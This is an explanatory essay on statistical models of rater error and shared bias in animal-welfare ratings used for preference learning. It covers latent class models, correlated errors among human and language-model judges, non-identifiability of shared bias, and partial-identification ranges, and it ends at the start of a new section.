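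2. **Expectation step.** Use these rates to calculate each man's probability of having thickening. For the 23 men in whom only reader 1 saw it, the product for thickening is 0.045 × 0.855 × 0.25 × 0.158 = 0.0015, and the product for no thickening is 0.955 × 0.014 × 0.963 × 0.987 = 0.0129. The probability is about 10.5%, so the 23 men count as 2.4 affected men.
3. **Maximisation step.** Recalculate the rates from these fractional counts. The affected men now add up to 79.7, or 4.7% of the total. Reader 1 missed 13.8 of them, so the miss rate rises from 14.5% to 17.4%.

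| Readers who saw thickening | Men | Probability of thickening | Expected number affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 34 | 99.97% | 34.0 |
| 1 and 3 | 19 | 97.9% | 18.6 |
| 1 and 2 | 12 | 90.3% | 10.8 |
| 2 and 3 | 11 | 90.2% | 9.9 |
| Only 1 | 23 | 10.5% | 2.4 |
| Only 3 | 21 | 10.4% | 2.2 |
| Only 2 | 59 | 2.2% | 1.3 |
| None | 1,513 | 0.03% | 0.4 |

Walter and Irwig's final estimates are that the three readers had miss rates of 23.5%, 35.6% and 25.1%, and that 5.4% of the men were affected. Comparing each reader with the majority had given lower miss rates because the reader's own vote counted toward the majority. Reader 1's miss rate has a standard error of 11 percentage points, since only about 90 of the men were affected. If few hens in the footage are in severe pain, estimates of how often raters overlook it will be just as imprecise.

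Error rates matter even to a developer who only wants to know what share of a flock is in pain. If 5% of the hens are in pain, raters like Ana would say yes for 13% of the flock, because their false alarms outnumber the cases they detect. Rating more hens would only measure the 13% more precisely. Hanada and Futami (2026) point out more generally, in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, that neither more examples nor a majority vote necessarily removes this kind of bias. A developer who knows the error rates can remove it by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the share of yes ratings, then dividing by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate: (0.13 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10) = 0.05.

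The model also assumes that every item has one true answer. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) finds that, in two datasets, the model's output diverges from the raw share of people who gave each answer. This is a drawback for anyone who wants to learn how people's opinions differ. The model is much better suited to judging whether a hen is in pain than to judging how much her pain should count.

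### Scores on a scale

When raters score welfare from −10 to +10 instead of saying yes or no, the simplest model gives each rater a straight line:

r = a + s × w + error

The severity, a, is what the rater adds to or takes off every score. The sensitivity, s, is how far the rater's score moves when the animal's welfare moves by one point. A hen with sore feet might have welfare w = −6 and a contented one w = +4. Without random error, a harsh rater with a = −1 and s = 0.5 scores them −4 and +1, and a generous rater with a = 1 and s = 1 scores them −5 and +5. Averaging the two raters' scores gives a difference of 7.5 points between the hens, but the true difference is 10. Subtracting a from each rater's scores and then dividing by s recovers −6 and +4 for both.

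The correction magnifies random error for insensitive raters. A one-point error by the harsh rater becomes two points after dividing by 0.5. If both raters are equally erratic, the best weighted average gives the generous rater four times as much weight, because the weights are proportional to s².

A developer can estimate raters' relative sensitivities without knowing any hen's welfare if the raters' errors are unrelated. The covariance of two raters' scores, which measures how much the scores rise and fall together, then equals the product of their sensitivities and the variance of welfare. If the covariance between Ana's and Cleo's scores is twice that between Ben's and Cleo's, Ana is twice as sensitive as Ben. This method gives only the ratio of sensitivities, so the scale's zero point and unit have to come from an anchor. A low sensitivity could still reflect either low belief or low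 concern.

There is some evidence that people who score animals differ in both ways. In 2012, *Evaluating observer agreement of scoring systems for foot integrity and footrot lesions* used a related model to analyse how observers scored the feet of sheep. Some observers were biased relative to others, and some used wider categories, so that a foot had to get much worse before its score changed. For footrot scored from photographs and videos, the widths differed mainly in the middle of the scale, a pattern that a single straight line per rater would miss. Each observer was almost perfectly consistent between occasions, so the paper recommends having the same person do all the scoring. This would make differences between sheep more reliable, but it would not remove any bias in that person's scores.

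### A reliability for each rater in comparisons

Preference learners mostly receive comparisons of two answers. The Bradley-Terry model treats all raters as interchangeable, but Liu and colleagues describe a common extension that gives each rater a reliability, β:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (R(A) − R(B))))

When A's reward is higher by 0.85, a rater with β = 1 chooses A 70% of the time, and a rater with β = 2 chooses it 85% of the time. A rater with β = 0 chooses at random, and a rater with a negative β tends to choose the answer with the lower reward.

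A single reliability β per rater is too crude if the rater understands some animals better than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dog owner has a reliability of 2 on questions about dogs and 0.2 on questions about fish. The better answer leads by 1 point for dogs and by 2 points for fish, because more is at stake for the fish. The owner picks the better answer 88% of the time for dogs and 60% of the time for fish. If the model uses a β of 1.1 for both, those percentages imply a lead of 1.8 for dogs and 0.4 for fish. The model therefore underestimates what is at stake for the fish because the owner knows little about them.

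Liu and colleagues note that a rater may be reliable on some types of prompt and unreliable on others, and they cite models that let β vary with the context or the rater's background. A separate β for fish would solve the problem in the example if other raters in the data could judge fish well. But if every rater had a β of 0.2 on fish, their choices would be the same as if every rater had a β of 2 and the answers differed a tenth as much.

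The word "reliability" is also misleading, because the model measures how closely a rater follows the rewards that best fit everyone's choices. If the three raters who preferred the roomier garden shed know more about hens than the seven who did not, and the same split recurs on other questions, the model may give the three a low or even negative β. Walter and Irwig similarly noted that observers who often disagree with the majority may be no less accurate but using different criteria.

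### Enough raters or enough flocks

When R raters each give a yes-or-no answer, there are 2R + 1 unknowns: two error rates for each rater and the share of hens in pain. The answers form 2^R patterns, such as yes-yes-no, whose frequencies must add up to one, so the data supply 2^R − 1 independent facts. With one or two raters there are fewer facts than unknowns, and with three there are seven of each. Hanada and Futami show that three raters are enough to determine all the unknowns if each rater's answers carry some information and the model's other assumptions hold. Three raters provide no spare facts for testing those assumptions, but four raters provide six.

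*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) shows that two raters (or two tests) are enough to estimate their error rates if they are applied to two populations in which the condition is not equally common. Each population supplies three facts, and the second adds only one unknown, so there are six facts and six unknowns.

Suppose that Ana and Ben judge whether each hen in two flocks is in pain. In the crowded flock, each says yes for 40% of the hens, and both say yes for 25%. In the roomier flock, each says yes for 22%, and both say yes for 10.6%. Let μ be the share of a flock in pain, and let δ be the gap between a rater's detection and false-alarm rates, which we assume for simplicity is the same for both raters.

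- The 18-point difference in yes answers between the flocks equals δ times the difference in μ.
- Answers with nothing in common would coincide on 0.40 × 0.40 = 16% of the crowded flock and 0.22 × 0.22 = 4.8% of the roomier one. Ana and Ben coincide more often because they are responding to the same pain. The excess in each flock, 0.09 and 0.058, equals δ² × μ × (1 − μ).

The only solution with a positive δ is δ = 0.6, with 50% of the crowded flock and 20% of the roomier one in pain. The false-alarm rate is then 0.40 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.10, and the detection rate is 0.10 + 0.6 = 0.70. This calculation doesn't require knowing in advance how many hens in either flock were in pain.

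Veterinary researchers often use this design for disease tests. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the design's three conditions: the disease is more common in one population than in the other, each test has the same error rates in both, and the tests' errors are independent given the animal's true state. *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland* gives the rule that R tests need at least R / (2^(R−1) − 1) populations, so two tests need two populations and three tests need one.

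Constant error rates are a less safe assumption for people than for blood tests. The students who scored hens on video gave more favourable scores when they thought the farm was organic. A bias like this would be a problem if the two populations were an organic farm and a conventional one, which would otherwise be a natural choice. Suppose that 30% of the hens on each farm are in pain. On the organic farm, Ana and Ben each say yes, as usual, for 70% of the hens in pain and 10% of the others. On the conventional farm, the label makes them readier to say yes about any hen, and the rates rise to 80% and 20%. The Hui-Walter model then fits their answers perfectly with 41% of the organic hens and 59% of the conventional ones in pain. The estimated difference between the farms comes entirely from the raters' prejudice, and because the model needs all six facts to make its estimates, no data are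 left to check for the mistake.

*Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracies for Brachyspira hyodysenteriae* warns that estimates of this kind always depend partly on the model used to produce them. For ratings, a safer pair of populations would be two flocks that look alike on screen but differ in how many hens are lame. The raters would not know which flock they were watching.

### Raters who do better than chance

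Even with enough raters, every solution has an alternative that predicts exactly the same answers. The alternative swaps the labels "in pain" and "not in pain" and exchanges each rater's detection and false-alarm rates, so 70% and 10% become 10% and 70%. Hanada and Futami choose between the two solutions by assuming that at least one designated rater says yes more often when the true answer is yes. An algorithm that starts from the majority's verdict usually builds in a similar assumption about the majority.

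The assumption is reasonable for a limping dog but less safe for animals that few people know well. If pain makes a fish keep still and raters mistake stillness for calm, they will report pain more often in healthy fish than in injured ones. The model would then separate the two groups correctly but label the healthy fish as in pain and the injured fish as pain-free.

Raters who guess cause a different problem. If Cleo has no idea what pain looks like in a fish, her answers are unrelated to the truth, and the panel of three is in effect a panel of two. The data then no longer determine Ana's and Ben's error rates, even though there are still seven facts for seven unknowns. If raters know only a little, the data still determine their error rates, but the rates are hard to estimate. When a rater's detection rate is only 0.1 above the false-alarm rate, correcting the share of yes answers means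 dividing by 0.1, which multiplies any random error in that share by ten.

### Independent errors

All of these models assume that raters' errors are independent once the truth is known. *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies* explains that if we know whether an animal is infected, one test's result should not change what we expect from a second test. Likewise, if we know that a hen is in pain, hearing that Ana said no should not make us think Ben is more likely to say no.

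Raters can have the same weakness without breaking this rule. If Ana, Ben and Cleo each overlook a random half of the hens in pain, independently of one another, the Dawid-Skene model can still estimate their error rates correctly. If they tend to overlook the same hens, they break the rule and the model's estimates can be wrong.

Diet and culture are likely to make raters err about the same animals. People who eat chicken may discount signs of pain in a farmed hen but notice them in a pet hen, and two such raters would miss pain in the same birds. Mentioning slaughter lowered people's average ratings of cows' and lambs' minds, so a visible cue about an animal's use could shift many raters' answers about the same animals. Culture also influences which species people eat, keep at home or ever see, so raters from one country may be wrong about the same species. An analyst who suspects a particular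 cue, such as a farm setting, can estimate error rates separately for farmed and pet hens, but this doesn't account for cues the analyst hasn't considered.

Some hens are harder to judge than others, which also makes raters' errors coincide. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) describes GLAD, a model that allows for this by giving each rater an ability and each item an ease. The probability of a right answer is 1 / (1 + e^(−ability × ease)), so every rater has a 50% chance of being right when the ease is zero. But each item has the same ease for all raters, so GLAD cannot represent a hen whose pain is hard to see only for people who eat chicken.

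A modest amount of shared error is enough to bias the Dawid-Skene model's estimates. Suppose that Ana's and Ben's errors have a correlation of 0.2 given the truth, as they would if Ben copied Ana a fifth of the time, while Cleo's errors are independent. All three still have the same accuracy, and half of the hens are in pain. With unlimited data, the model would estimate detection and false-alarm rates of 77% and 7% for Ana and Ben, and 68% and 15% for Cleo. The extra agreement between Ana and Ben raises their estimated accuracy. When they say yes and Cleo says no, the true probability of pain is 86%, but the model's estimate is 97%. The same problem may have affected the X-ray results. Readers 1 and 3 came out as the more accurate pair, but Walter and Irwig point out that correlated errors between those two would also fit the results.

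Nobody appears to have measured how far people's errors about animals coincide. The most detailed recent measurements come from language models that other researchers use as judges of text. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, summarise shared error with an effective number of judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The average of ten judges with an average correlation of 0.21 was about as precise as the average of 3.5 independent judges, but this figure does not predict how often the majority is right. If the same formula held for people rating hens, the average of a thousand raters whose errors had a correlation of 0.1 would be about as precise as that of ten independent raters. Ten ratings for each of 100 hens are also not 1,000 independent observations. In up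 to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, a test that counted every vote separately found a significant difference, but a test that counted each item once did not.

The more accurate judges were not more independent. Three leading models from different companies were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. It is worth checking whether poultry vets' errors are also correlated, since vets have similar training and perhaps the same idea of what a hen in pain looks like.

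*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine language models were worth only 2 to 2.5 independent judges on three tasks about how statements relate to each other. On one task, the models were all wrong on 9.1% of the items where they agreed unanimously, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The paper also estimated that ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones. That estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable, so it cannot show whether particular groups of people err together, which matters when raters share a diet or culture.

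The Dawid-Skene model did little to help. It was right on 70.7% of the items in one of Kohli's datasets, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote, and on 89.5% compared with 88.7% in another. But in the simulations of *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), where the annotators erred independently by design, the model beat majority voting by six to seven percentage points.

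The method can work with real human raters. Hanada and Futami tested it on photographs that three people had each labelled, with the labels reduced to "animal" or "vehicle". They adjusted an image classifier's probabilities to match the labels, first directly and then after correcting for estimated error rates. The direct adjustment brought the probabilities closer to the annotators' answers but further from the reference answers, while the corrected adjustment brought them closer to the reference answers but further from the annotators'. The annotators' errors were not guaranteed to be independent, but mistaking a frog for a truck is usually a slip, unlike an error about animal welfare that people make because they eat animals.

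Knowing the average correlation is not enough to choose a remedy. Hossain and colleagues distinguish errors that most judges share from errors concentrated in a smaller group. Where most judges shared the errors, it helped to give less credit to agreement among judges whose errors correlated. Where a small group was at fault, it helped to count only the support from outside that group, and the average correlation could fall while the majority became less reliable. No fixed rule they tried was best in both situations, so they propose using a small set of items with known answers to choose one. Nakamura (2025), in *Surrogate Representation Inference for Noisy Text and Image Annotations*, similarly uses a few labels that the researcher supplies to check whether annotators' errors depend on the truth or on the content of what they label. Such labels are harder to supply for animal welfare, because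 carefully applying a coding rule can settle whether a speech is hostile to immigrants but not whether a hen is in pain.

Without such a set, a developer can judge raters only by how much they agree with each other. Suppose that eight of ten raters eat chicken and overlook pain in the same farmed hens, while the other two notice it. The model will tend to score the eight as accurate and the two as prone to false alarms, just as it would if the eight were right.

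## Why ratings alone cannot reveal a bias that raters share

If eight of ten raters overlook a farmed hen's pain and two notice it, the developer can see that the raters disagree. If all ten overlook it, the ratings contain no sign of a mistake, and adding raters who share the bias makes the wrong answer look more certain.

### A thousand raters who are all two points too low

Suppose that raters score how much it would improve a hen's welfare to treat her for lameness, on a scale from 0 to 10. To leave out the confound between belief and concern, assume that they simply report what they believe. Rater i's score is then

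r_i = w + c + e_i

Here w is the true improvement in welfare, c is a bias that all the raters share, and e_i is the rater's own error, which averages zero across raters. Now add any number k to the true improvement and subtract it from the bias:

(w + k) + (c − k) + e_i = w + c + e_i

If an animal's welfare w were higher and the raters' shared bias c were lower by the same amount, every rating would stay the same. Unlimited ratings would therefore determine the sum w + c, but not how much of it is welfare and how much is bias.

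Suppose the true improvement is 6, the shared bias is −2 and the raters' own errors have a standard deviation of 1.5. The scores centre on 4. They would look the same if the true improvement were 4 and there were no shared bias, or if the improvement were 1 and the shared bias were +3. The table shows what a developer gains by recruiting more raters. Its intervals are centred on 4, and the typical error is the root-mean-square distance between the average rating and the true value of 6.

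| Raters | Standard error | 95% interval | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 to 6.9 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 3.1 to 4.9 | 2.06 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 3.7 to 4.3 | 2.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 3.9 to 4.1 | 2.00 |

With one rater, the interval is wide enough to include the true value, 6. With 1,000 raters, the standard error is 1.5 / √1,000, or about 0.05, and the true value is about 40 standard errors from the estimate. Going from ten raters to 1,000 makes the estimate more precise but hardly any closer to 6.

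A developer can get a more realistic interval by allowing for the bias. Suppose that before collecting any ratings, the developer estimates the improvement at 5, with a standard deviation of 3, and the bias at 0, with a standard deviation of 2. Unlimited ratings then show that the improvement and the bias add up to 4, which is 1 point lower than expected. If both uncertainties follow bell curves, Bayes' rule attributes 9/13 of the shortfall to the improvement and 4/13 to the bias, in proportion to their variances. The new estimate of the improvement is 4.3, with a standard deviation of 1.7. More ratings can't reduce that 1.7, because it depends only on the two standard deviations the developer assumed at the start.

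### Which comparisons survive

Suppose fresh litter for dust-bathing would improve a hen's welfare by 3 points, and raters also put this 2 points too low, at 1. The same raters judge dogs correctly and give treating a lame dog its true value of 5.

| Comparison | Truth | Ratings | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many points more a hen gains from treatment than from litter | 6 − 3 = 3 | 4 − 1 = 3 | Yes |
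| How many times as much she gains from treatment | 6 / 3 = 2 | 4 / 1 = 4 | No |
| Whether a lame hen or a lame dog gains more from treatment | The hen, by 6 to 5 | The dog, by 5 to 4 | No |
| Whether treating a hen is worth a cost equal to 5 points | Yes | No | No |

The distorted ratio can lead a charity with a limited budget to choose the worse option, even if it compares hens only with hens. If treatment costs $2 a hen and litter costs $0.80, treatment really provides 3 points per dollar and litter 3.75. According to the ratings, treatment provides 2 points per dollar and litter only 1.25, so a charity that relied on them would choose treatment.

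The difference of 3 points is right only because the bias shifts both ratings by the same number of points. If raters believed that hens feel only two-thirds as much as they actually do, they would rate the improvements at 4 and 2. The ratio would be right, but the difference would be too small. We cannot tell from the ratings which kind of bias produced them, since raters who were always 2 points too low would also answer 4 and 2 if the true improvements were 6 and 4. Both kinds of bias preserve the order of the two conditions, so the order is the safest conclusion.

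Comparisons across years have a similar weakness. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) shows that people who score successive batches of AI agents' work can reveal a change in quality if their standards stay constant. A drift in everyone's standards would look the same as a real change. If hens' average score rises from 4 to 4.5 over five years, their lives may have improved, or the raters may have started giving the same lives higher scores.

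Comparisons across species are difficult even without raters. Browning (2023), in *Welfare comparisons within and across species*, points out that when two animals differ on a measured indicator of welfare, their welfare may differ or the indicator may relate to welfare differently in each. To compare them, researchers have to assume that the animals are similar in some respect, an assumption that is better justified for some pairs of animals than for others.

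A high correlation between the ratings and some trusted standard would not rule out a shared bias either, because subtracting 2 from every score leaves the correlation unchanged. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that the average severity of language models scoring essays differed by 219 points on a scale from 0 to 1,000, but the correlations that researchers commonly use to choose a judge were all between 0.47 and 0.56. The models' severity also varied with the quality of the essay, so subtracting a constant from each model's scores would not have fully corrected them.

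### The lame cows that farmers miss

Many farmers underestimate how many of their cows are lame, and this shared error was found only because other people examined the cows. For *German Farmers' Awareness of Lameness in Their Dairy Herds* (Jensen, Oehm and colleagues, 2022), vets visited 765 farms to watch the cows walk, and asked each farmer how many were lame. In the north of Germany, the vets found a median of 23.1% of cows lame, while the farmers' median estimate was 9.5%. In the east, the vets' median was 39.1%, but the farmers' was again 9.5%.

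Farmers in the east underestimated lameness by more than those in the other region, so even a comparison within one species fails. Someone with only the farmers' estimates would have concluded that lameness was equally common in both regions, because the median answer was the same among about 250 farmers in each. Within each region, the estimates still had a rank correlation of between 0.31 and 0.52 with the vets' findings. Choosing more sympathetic farmers would probably not have helped, because those who agreed that seeing a cow in pain affected them noticed a smaller share of their lame cows than those who disagreed or were undecided.

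The vets are an imperfect standard, since they agreed with one another only moderately. Some of the gap may also come from farmers who call a cow lame only when the problem is severe. But *Lameness in Beef Cattle* found that British beef farmers' estimates were on average 7 percentage points lower than a researcher's when the farmers did not know the researcher's scoring system, and still 6 points lower when they did. A review of other studies, *Dairy Farmers’ Perceptions of and Actions in Relation to Lameness Management*, reports that most farmers were about a third as likely as trained staff to detect lame cows.

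Vets could detect the farmers' error because anyone with enough training can see a limp, but they could not have checked in the same way whether farmers also underestimated how much a limp hurts.

### Shared bias in comparisons of answers

Methods that learn from comparisons instead of scores have the same problem. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) proves this for a version of direct preference optimization, a method that trains a chatbot on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. The paper's version gives each rater a number for how strongly they favour answers with a certain attribute, such as length, regardless of quality.

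In an application to animals, the attribute could be whether an answer protects fish. Suppose an answer that does so is 2 points better than its rival, but Ana's bias lowers her judgement of it by 2.5 points and Ben's lowers his by 1.5. They vote as if its lead were −0.5 and +0.5 respectively, so by the Bradley-Terry formula Ana chooses it 38% of the time and Ben 62%. The percentages would be the same if the two answers were equally good, Ana's bias lowered her judgement by 0.5 and Ben's raised his by 0.5. The votes show that Ana judges fish-friendly answers one point lower than Ben does, but not whether Ben is biased against them, biased in their favour or unbiased.

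Ferrara and Bonchi's proof with Rumi covers any number of raters. If enough of them have judged the same comparisons, the votes determine every difference between their biases, but never the average bias. More disagreement would not reveal the average, because it provides information only about the differences.

Their method nevertheless removed much of a shared bias in experiments. In one, they gave simulated raters a preference for answers signed with certain kinds of names. The original chatbot used the favoured names and the others equally often, but after ordinary training it chose the favoured names 96% of the time. The new method removed 81% to 95% of that shift, which was possible because the researchers used the original chatbot's habits as the standard. Ferrara and colleagues call the choice of standard a normative decision, which the raters' votes cannot determine. An even split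 is a sensible standard for names, but if a chatbot rarely considered fish before this training, using its original habits as the standard would preserve that neglect.

Asking raters more questions about each species would not by itself reveal a bias they share. Test designers face a comparable problem when a question is harder for one group of people than for another group of equal ability. *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) gives an example with five questions, of which three are fair and two favour one group by 0.6 and 0.8. If an analyst wrongly assumes that the question with the 0.8 bias is fair, the three fair questions appear to disfavour that group by 0.8, and the group's estimated ability rises by 0.8. This mistaken account predicts exactly the same answers as the correct one.

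One solution is to choose the account with the smallest total bias across the questions, which amounts to assuming that the median question is fair. This works in the example because three of the five questions are fair. With species in place of groups of people, the same rule would detect a question about facial expressions that disadvantages hens if raters judged hens fairly on most other questions. But if raters scored hens 2 points too low on all five questions, the rule would set every bias to zero and underestimate the hens' welfare by 2 points.

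### Behaviour does not divide uniquely into values and errors

These cases all reflect a more general result. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) considers an AI system that tries to work out what people want from what they do. The system has to divide their behaviour into a reward function, which represents their values, and a planner, which turns those values into actions and includes all of their mistakes. If the planner can be anything, every reward function is compatible with every behaviour.

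Take a rater who always prefers the answer that gives hens more room. Here are four explanations that fit equally well:

- The rater values the hens' welfare and chooses sensibly.
- The rater values nothing, and would choose these answers whatever their values were.
- The rater values only choosing these particular answers, and does so perfectly.
- The rater wants hens to suffer, and always chooses the answer that serves this aim worst.

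Observing the rater in more situations would not help, because the result already assumes that the system can predict everything the rater does.

Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Reversing both the values and the planner turns a program for the sensible rater into one for the rater who hates hens but bungles the ratings, and this takes very little extra code. Simplicity therefore gives almost no reason to prefer a set of values to its exact opposite. The two explanations in which the rater has no real concern for hens are also short, because each needs little more than a program that reproduces the rater's choices.

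Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is longer than these, since it has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. But human behaviour is complicated, so a complicated account of values and biases could still be the shortest way to produce it. An argument like theirs would also imply that physicists can't use simplicity to separate the laws of nature from the conditions in which the universe began. Strictly choosing the shortest program might even rule out the double reversal for being slightly longer. But differences that small can depend on the programming language, so they are a weak basis for deciding whether somebody wants hens to suffer.

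The ambiguity is much milder with the thousand raters, because we assumed that the error is constant, so only one number is unknown. Choosing the simplest explanation even gives a definite answer, which is that there is no shared bias and treatment improves a hen's welfare by 4, but that estimate is off by 2 points.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI system needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about values or rationality that it cannot learn from any observation of behaviour. People evidently make such assumptions too, since they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. Most of us would immediately reject the idea that a rater is a bungler who hates hens, but we would be relying on what we already assume about people, not on anything in the ratings.

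### An accurate rater in a different world

So far, the shared bias has been a number that raters add to their scores. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a bias in perception instead. A simulated user repeatedly chooses between options with unknown success rates, like someone trying several slot machines. After each choice, the user perceives a success or a failure and updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule. The user may misperceive some outcomes, and an observer who sees only the choices has to work out whether they do.

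If a fixed share of outcomes looks different from what it is, the observer can't tell. Let μ be an option's true success rate, u the probability that the user recognises a success, and v the probability that the user mistakes a failure for a success. The user then perceives success at the rate

ν = u × μ + v × (1 − μ)

An unbiased user whose options really succeed at the rate ν would have the same experiences as the biased user, with the same probabilities. If both start with the same beliefs and choose in the same way, their choices also have the same probabilities, however long the observer watches. In simulations with up to 800 choices per user, several methods of telling biased users from unbiased ones were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

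Biechy and colleagues' result applies to a rater who overlooks signs of suffering, although they do not discuss animals. Suppose that the rater repeatedly recommends either cages or an aviary, and after each recommendation watches one hen from the recommended system. The rater recognises every hen that is fine (u = 1), but mistakes 60% of suffering hens for fine ones (v = 0.6).

| Housing | Hens that suffer | Hens that seem to the rater to suffer |
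|---|---|---|
| Cages | 60% | 24% |
| Aviary | 20% | 8% |

This rater makes the same recommendations, with the same probabilities, as a perfectly observant rater would in a world where 24% of caged hens and 8% of aviary hens suffer. A learner that assumed the rater was perfectly observant would correctly conclude that aviaries are better. But it would estimate that moving 100 hens from cages to aviaries spares 16 from suffering, when the move really spares 40, and it might conclude that the move was not worth the cost.

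A worse bias can also reverse the ranking of options. One of the simulated users recognised only 30% of successes and mistook 80% of failures for successes, so the worse an option was, the better it seemed. A rater who mistook an injured fish's stillness for calm could likewise recommend the conditions that injure the most fish.

### Experiments that can expose a bias

An observer who can change what the user experiences may be able to detect the bias. Biechy and colleagues show that this works for a confirmation bias, in which the user discounts failures that contradict a confident belief. Such a user may get stuck with a poor option forever, because they mistake each failure for a success and become more confident.

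The observer can test for this by making a favourite option fail repeatedly. Suppose a user's beliefs rest on the equivalent of five successes and one failure, which gives an expected success rate of 83%. After 16 forced failures, an unbiased user counts five successes and 17 failures and expects a success rate of 23%. A biased user who perceived all 16 failures as successes counts 21 successes and one failure and expects 95%. The unbiased user will probably switch to something else, and the biased user will probably stay. In simulations, 16 forced failures separated the two types almost completely. When the observer had to wait for users to choose the option themselves, this took 27 rounds.

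The same test can fail to detect a fixed bias. If a user recognises every failure but misses some successes, they respond to forced failures just as an unbiased user would, so the observer learns nothing about the bias. The rater who overlooks suffering makes the opposite mistake, so showing this rater hens that are definitely suffering would reveal the bias, because an observant rater would report suffering in all of them and this one in only 40%. But the developer would first have to know that the hens were suffering, which is what the ratings were supposed to establish.

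Even a real change in the animals' lives doesn't reveal a bias that adds the same constant to every score. If raters score the benefit of treatment 2 points too low, and a better painkiller raises that benefit from 6 to 8, the average rating rises from 4 to 6. Unbiased raters would give the same averages if the benefit had risen from 4 to 6.

The intervention that works in simulations would be unacceptable with people if it meant inventing bad news about hens. Biechy and colleagues say researchers should never fabricate outcomes, and that tests should have participants' consent, low stakes and counter-evidence that participants can check. They also acknowledge that 16 failures in a row would frustrate real users, and that someone who resists the evidence may be right.

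An ethical version for raters could use real veterinary inspections. Raters who had agreed to take part would estimate how many hens are lame in two flocks, one from a kind of farm they trust and one from a kind they have no strong opinion about. They would say how confident they were, see a vet's findings for 20 hens from each flock, and estimate again. The researchers would explain how they chose the flocks and let raters watch videos of the inspections.

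Suppose a rater trusts the first farm as much as if they had already seen 20 of its hens, two of them lame, and so expects 10% of the flock to be lame. If the vet finds 12 lame hens among another 20, the rater should raise the estimate to 14 out of 40, or 35%. A rater who dismisses half of the 12 as unusual raises it only to 8 out of 40, or 20%. If the same rater accepts the vet's findings for the other flock, the bias probably depends on the rater's prior belief. If the rater dismisses half of the lame hens in both flocks, the bias looks fixed. The experiment can show this only because the vet supplies an independent answer. A randomly chosen control group that sees unrelated findings would help separate changes of belief from boredom or annoyance.

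This experiment would show how raters respond to evidence about lameness, but not whether they all underestimate how much a lame hen suffers, because the vet has no finding about suffering to show them.

### A range instead of a single estimate

When the ratings don't determine the answer, a developer can still work out which answers are consistent with them. Statisticians call a quantity partially identified if the data narrow it to a range but not a single value. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) calculates such ranges for panels of language models that label texts. It does not assume that the models' errors are independent, so all of the models may be wrong about the same texts.

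Without another assumption to replace independence, the range is too wide to be useful. Suppose raters are asked whether each hen in a flock is in pain, and they say yes for 30% of the hens. They may be reacting to something unrelated to pain, such as ruffled feathers, and say yes for 30% of the hens in pain and 30% of the others. The true share in pain could then be anything from 0% to 100%. Assuming that raters say yes at least as often for hens in pain as for other hens doesn't narrow the range, because the two rates could still be equal.

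Minimum levels of accuracy do narrow it. Suppose we know that raters say yes for at least 60% of the hens in pain and no for at least 90% of the others. The calculation has two steps:

1. **Upper limit.** At least 60% of the hens in pain received a yes, and only 30% of the flock did. The share in pain can therefore be at most 0.30 / 0.60 = 50%.
2. **Lower limit.** At most 10% of the pain-free hens received a yes. Even if raters detected every hen in pain, the share in pain must be at least (0.30 − 0.10) / 0.90 = 22%.

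Between 22% and 50% of the flock is in pain. If the two accuracy rates were exactly 60% and 90%, the figure would be 40%, but we know only that they are at least that high. The range holds however strongly the raters' errors coincide, and rating more hens would make only the 30% more precise.

The same approach works for scores. Suppose the shared bias in ratings of lame hens is between −3 and 0. An average rating of 4 then means that treatment improves a hen's welfare by 4 to 7 points. If treatment improves a dog's welfare by 5 points, we cannot tell from the ratings which animal gains more. If it improves the dog's welfare by 8 points, the dog gains more for any bias in that range.

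Chen and colleagues tested their method on 1,000 texts, of which experts had judged 65% to be toxic. GPT-4 labelled 56.2% as toxic. Judged by the experts' labels, it was right about 79.5% of the toxic texts and 87.1% of the non-toxic ones, which puts the share of toxic texts between 49.7% and 70.7%. Adding two less accurate models, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2, did not narrow this range. Allowing for uncertainty about the three models' accuracy widened it to between 46.8% and 74.4%.

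The original range widened to between 34.8% and 73.1% when the researchers ignored which model had given each answer and used only the number of models that had called each text toxic, together with the models' average accuracy. A developer should therefore record each rater's answer about each hen, not just the totals.

A range is often enough to make a decision. If a vet should be called whenever more than 20% of a flock is in pain, a range of 22% to 50% is enough to justify the call. If the threshold is 33%, it falls inside the range. More ratings of the same kind will not help then, and the developer would do better to find out how accurate the raters are.

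The range is reliable only if the minimums it assumes are correct. If raters detect 40% of the hens in pain and never raise a false alarm, a yes rate of 30% means that 75% of the flock is in pain, well outside the calculated range. If they might detect as few as 30%, the upper limit rises to 100%. Chen and colleagues obtained their accuracy rates from experts who had judged the same texts. A developer can't obtain accuracy rates for hens by checking how well the raters agree.

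## Evidence from outside the ratings that can fix the scale

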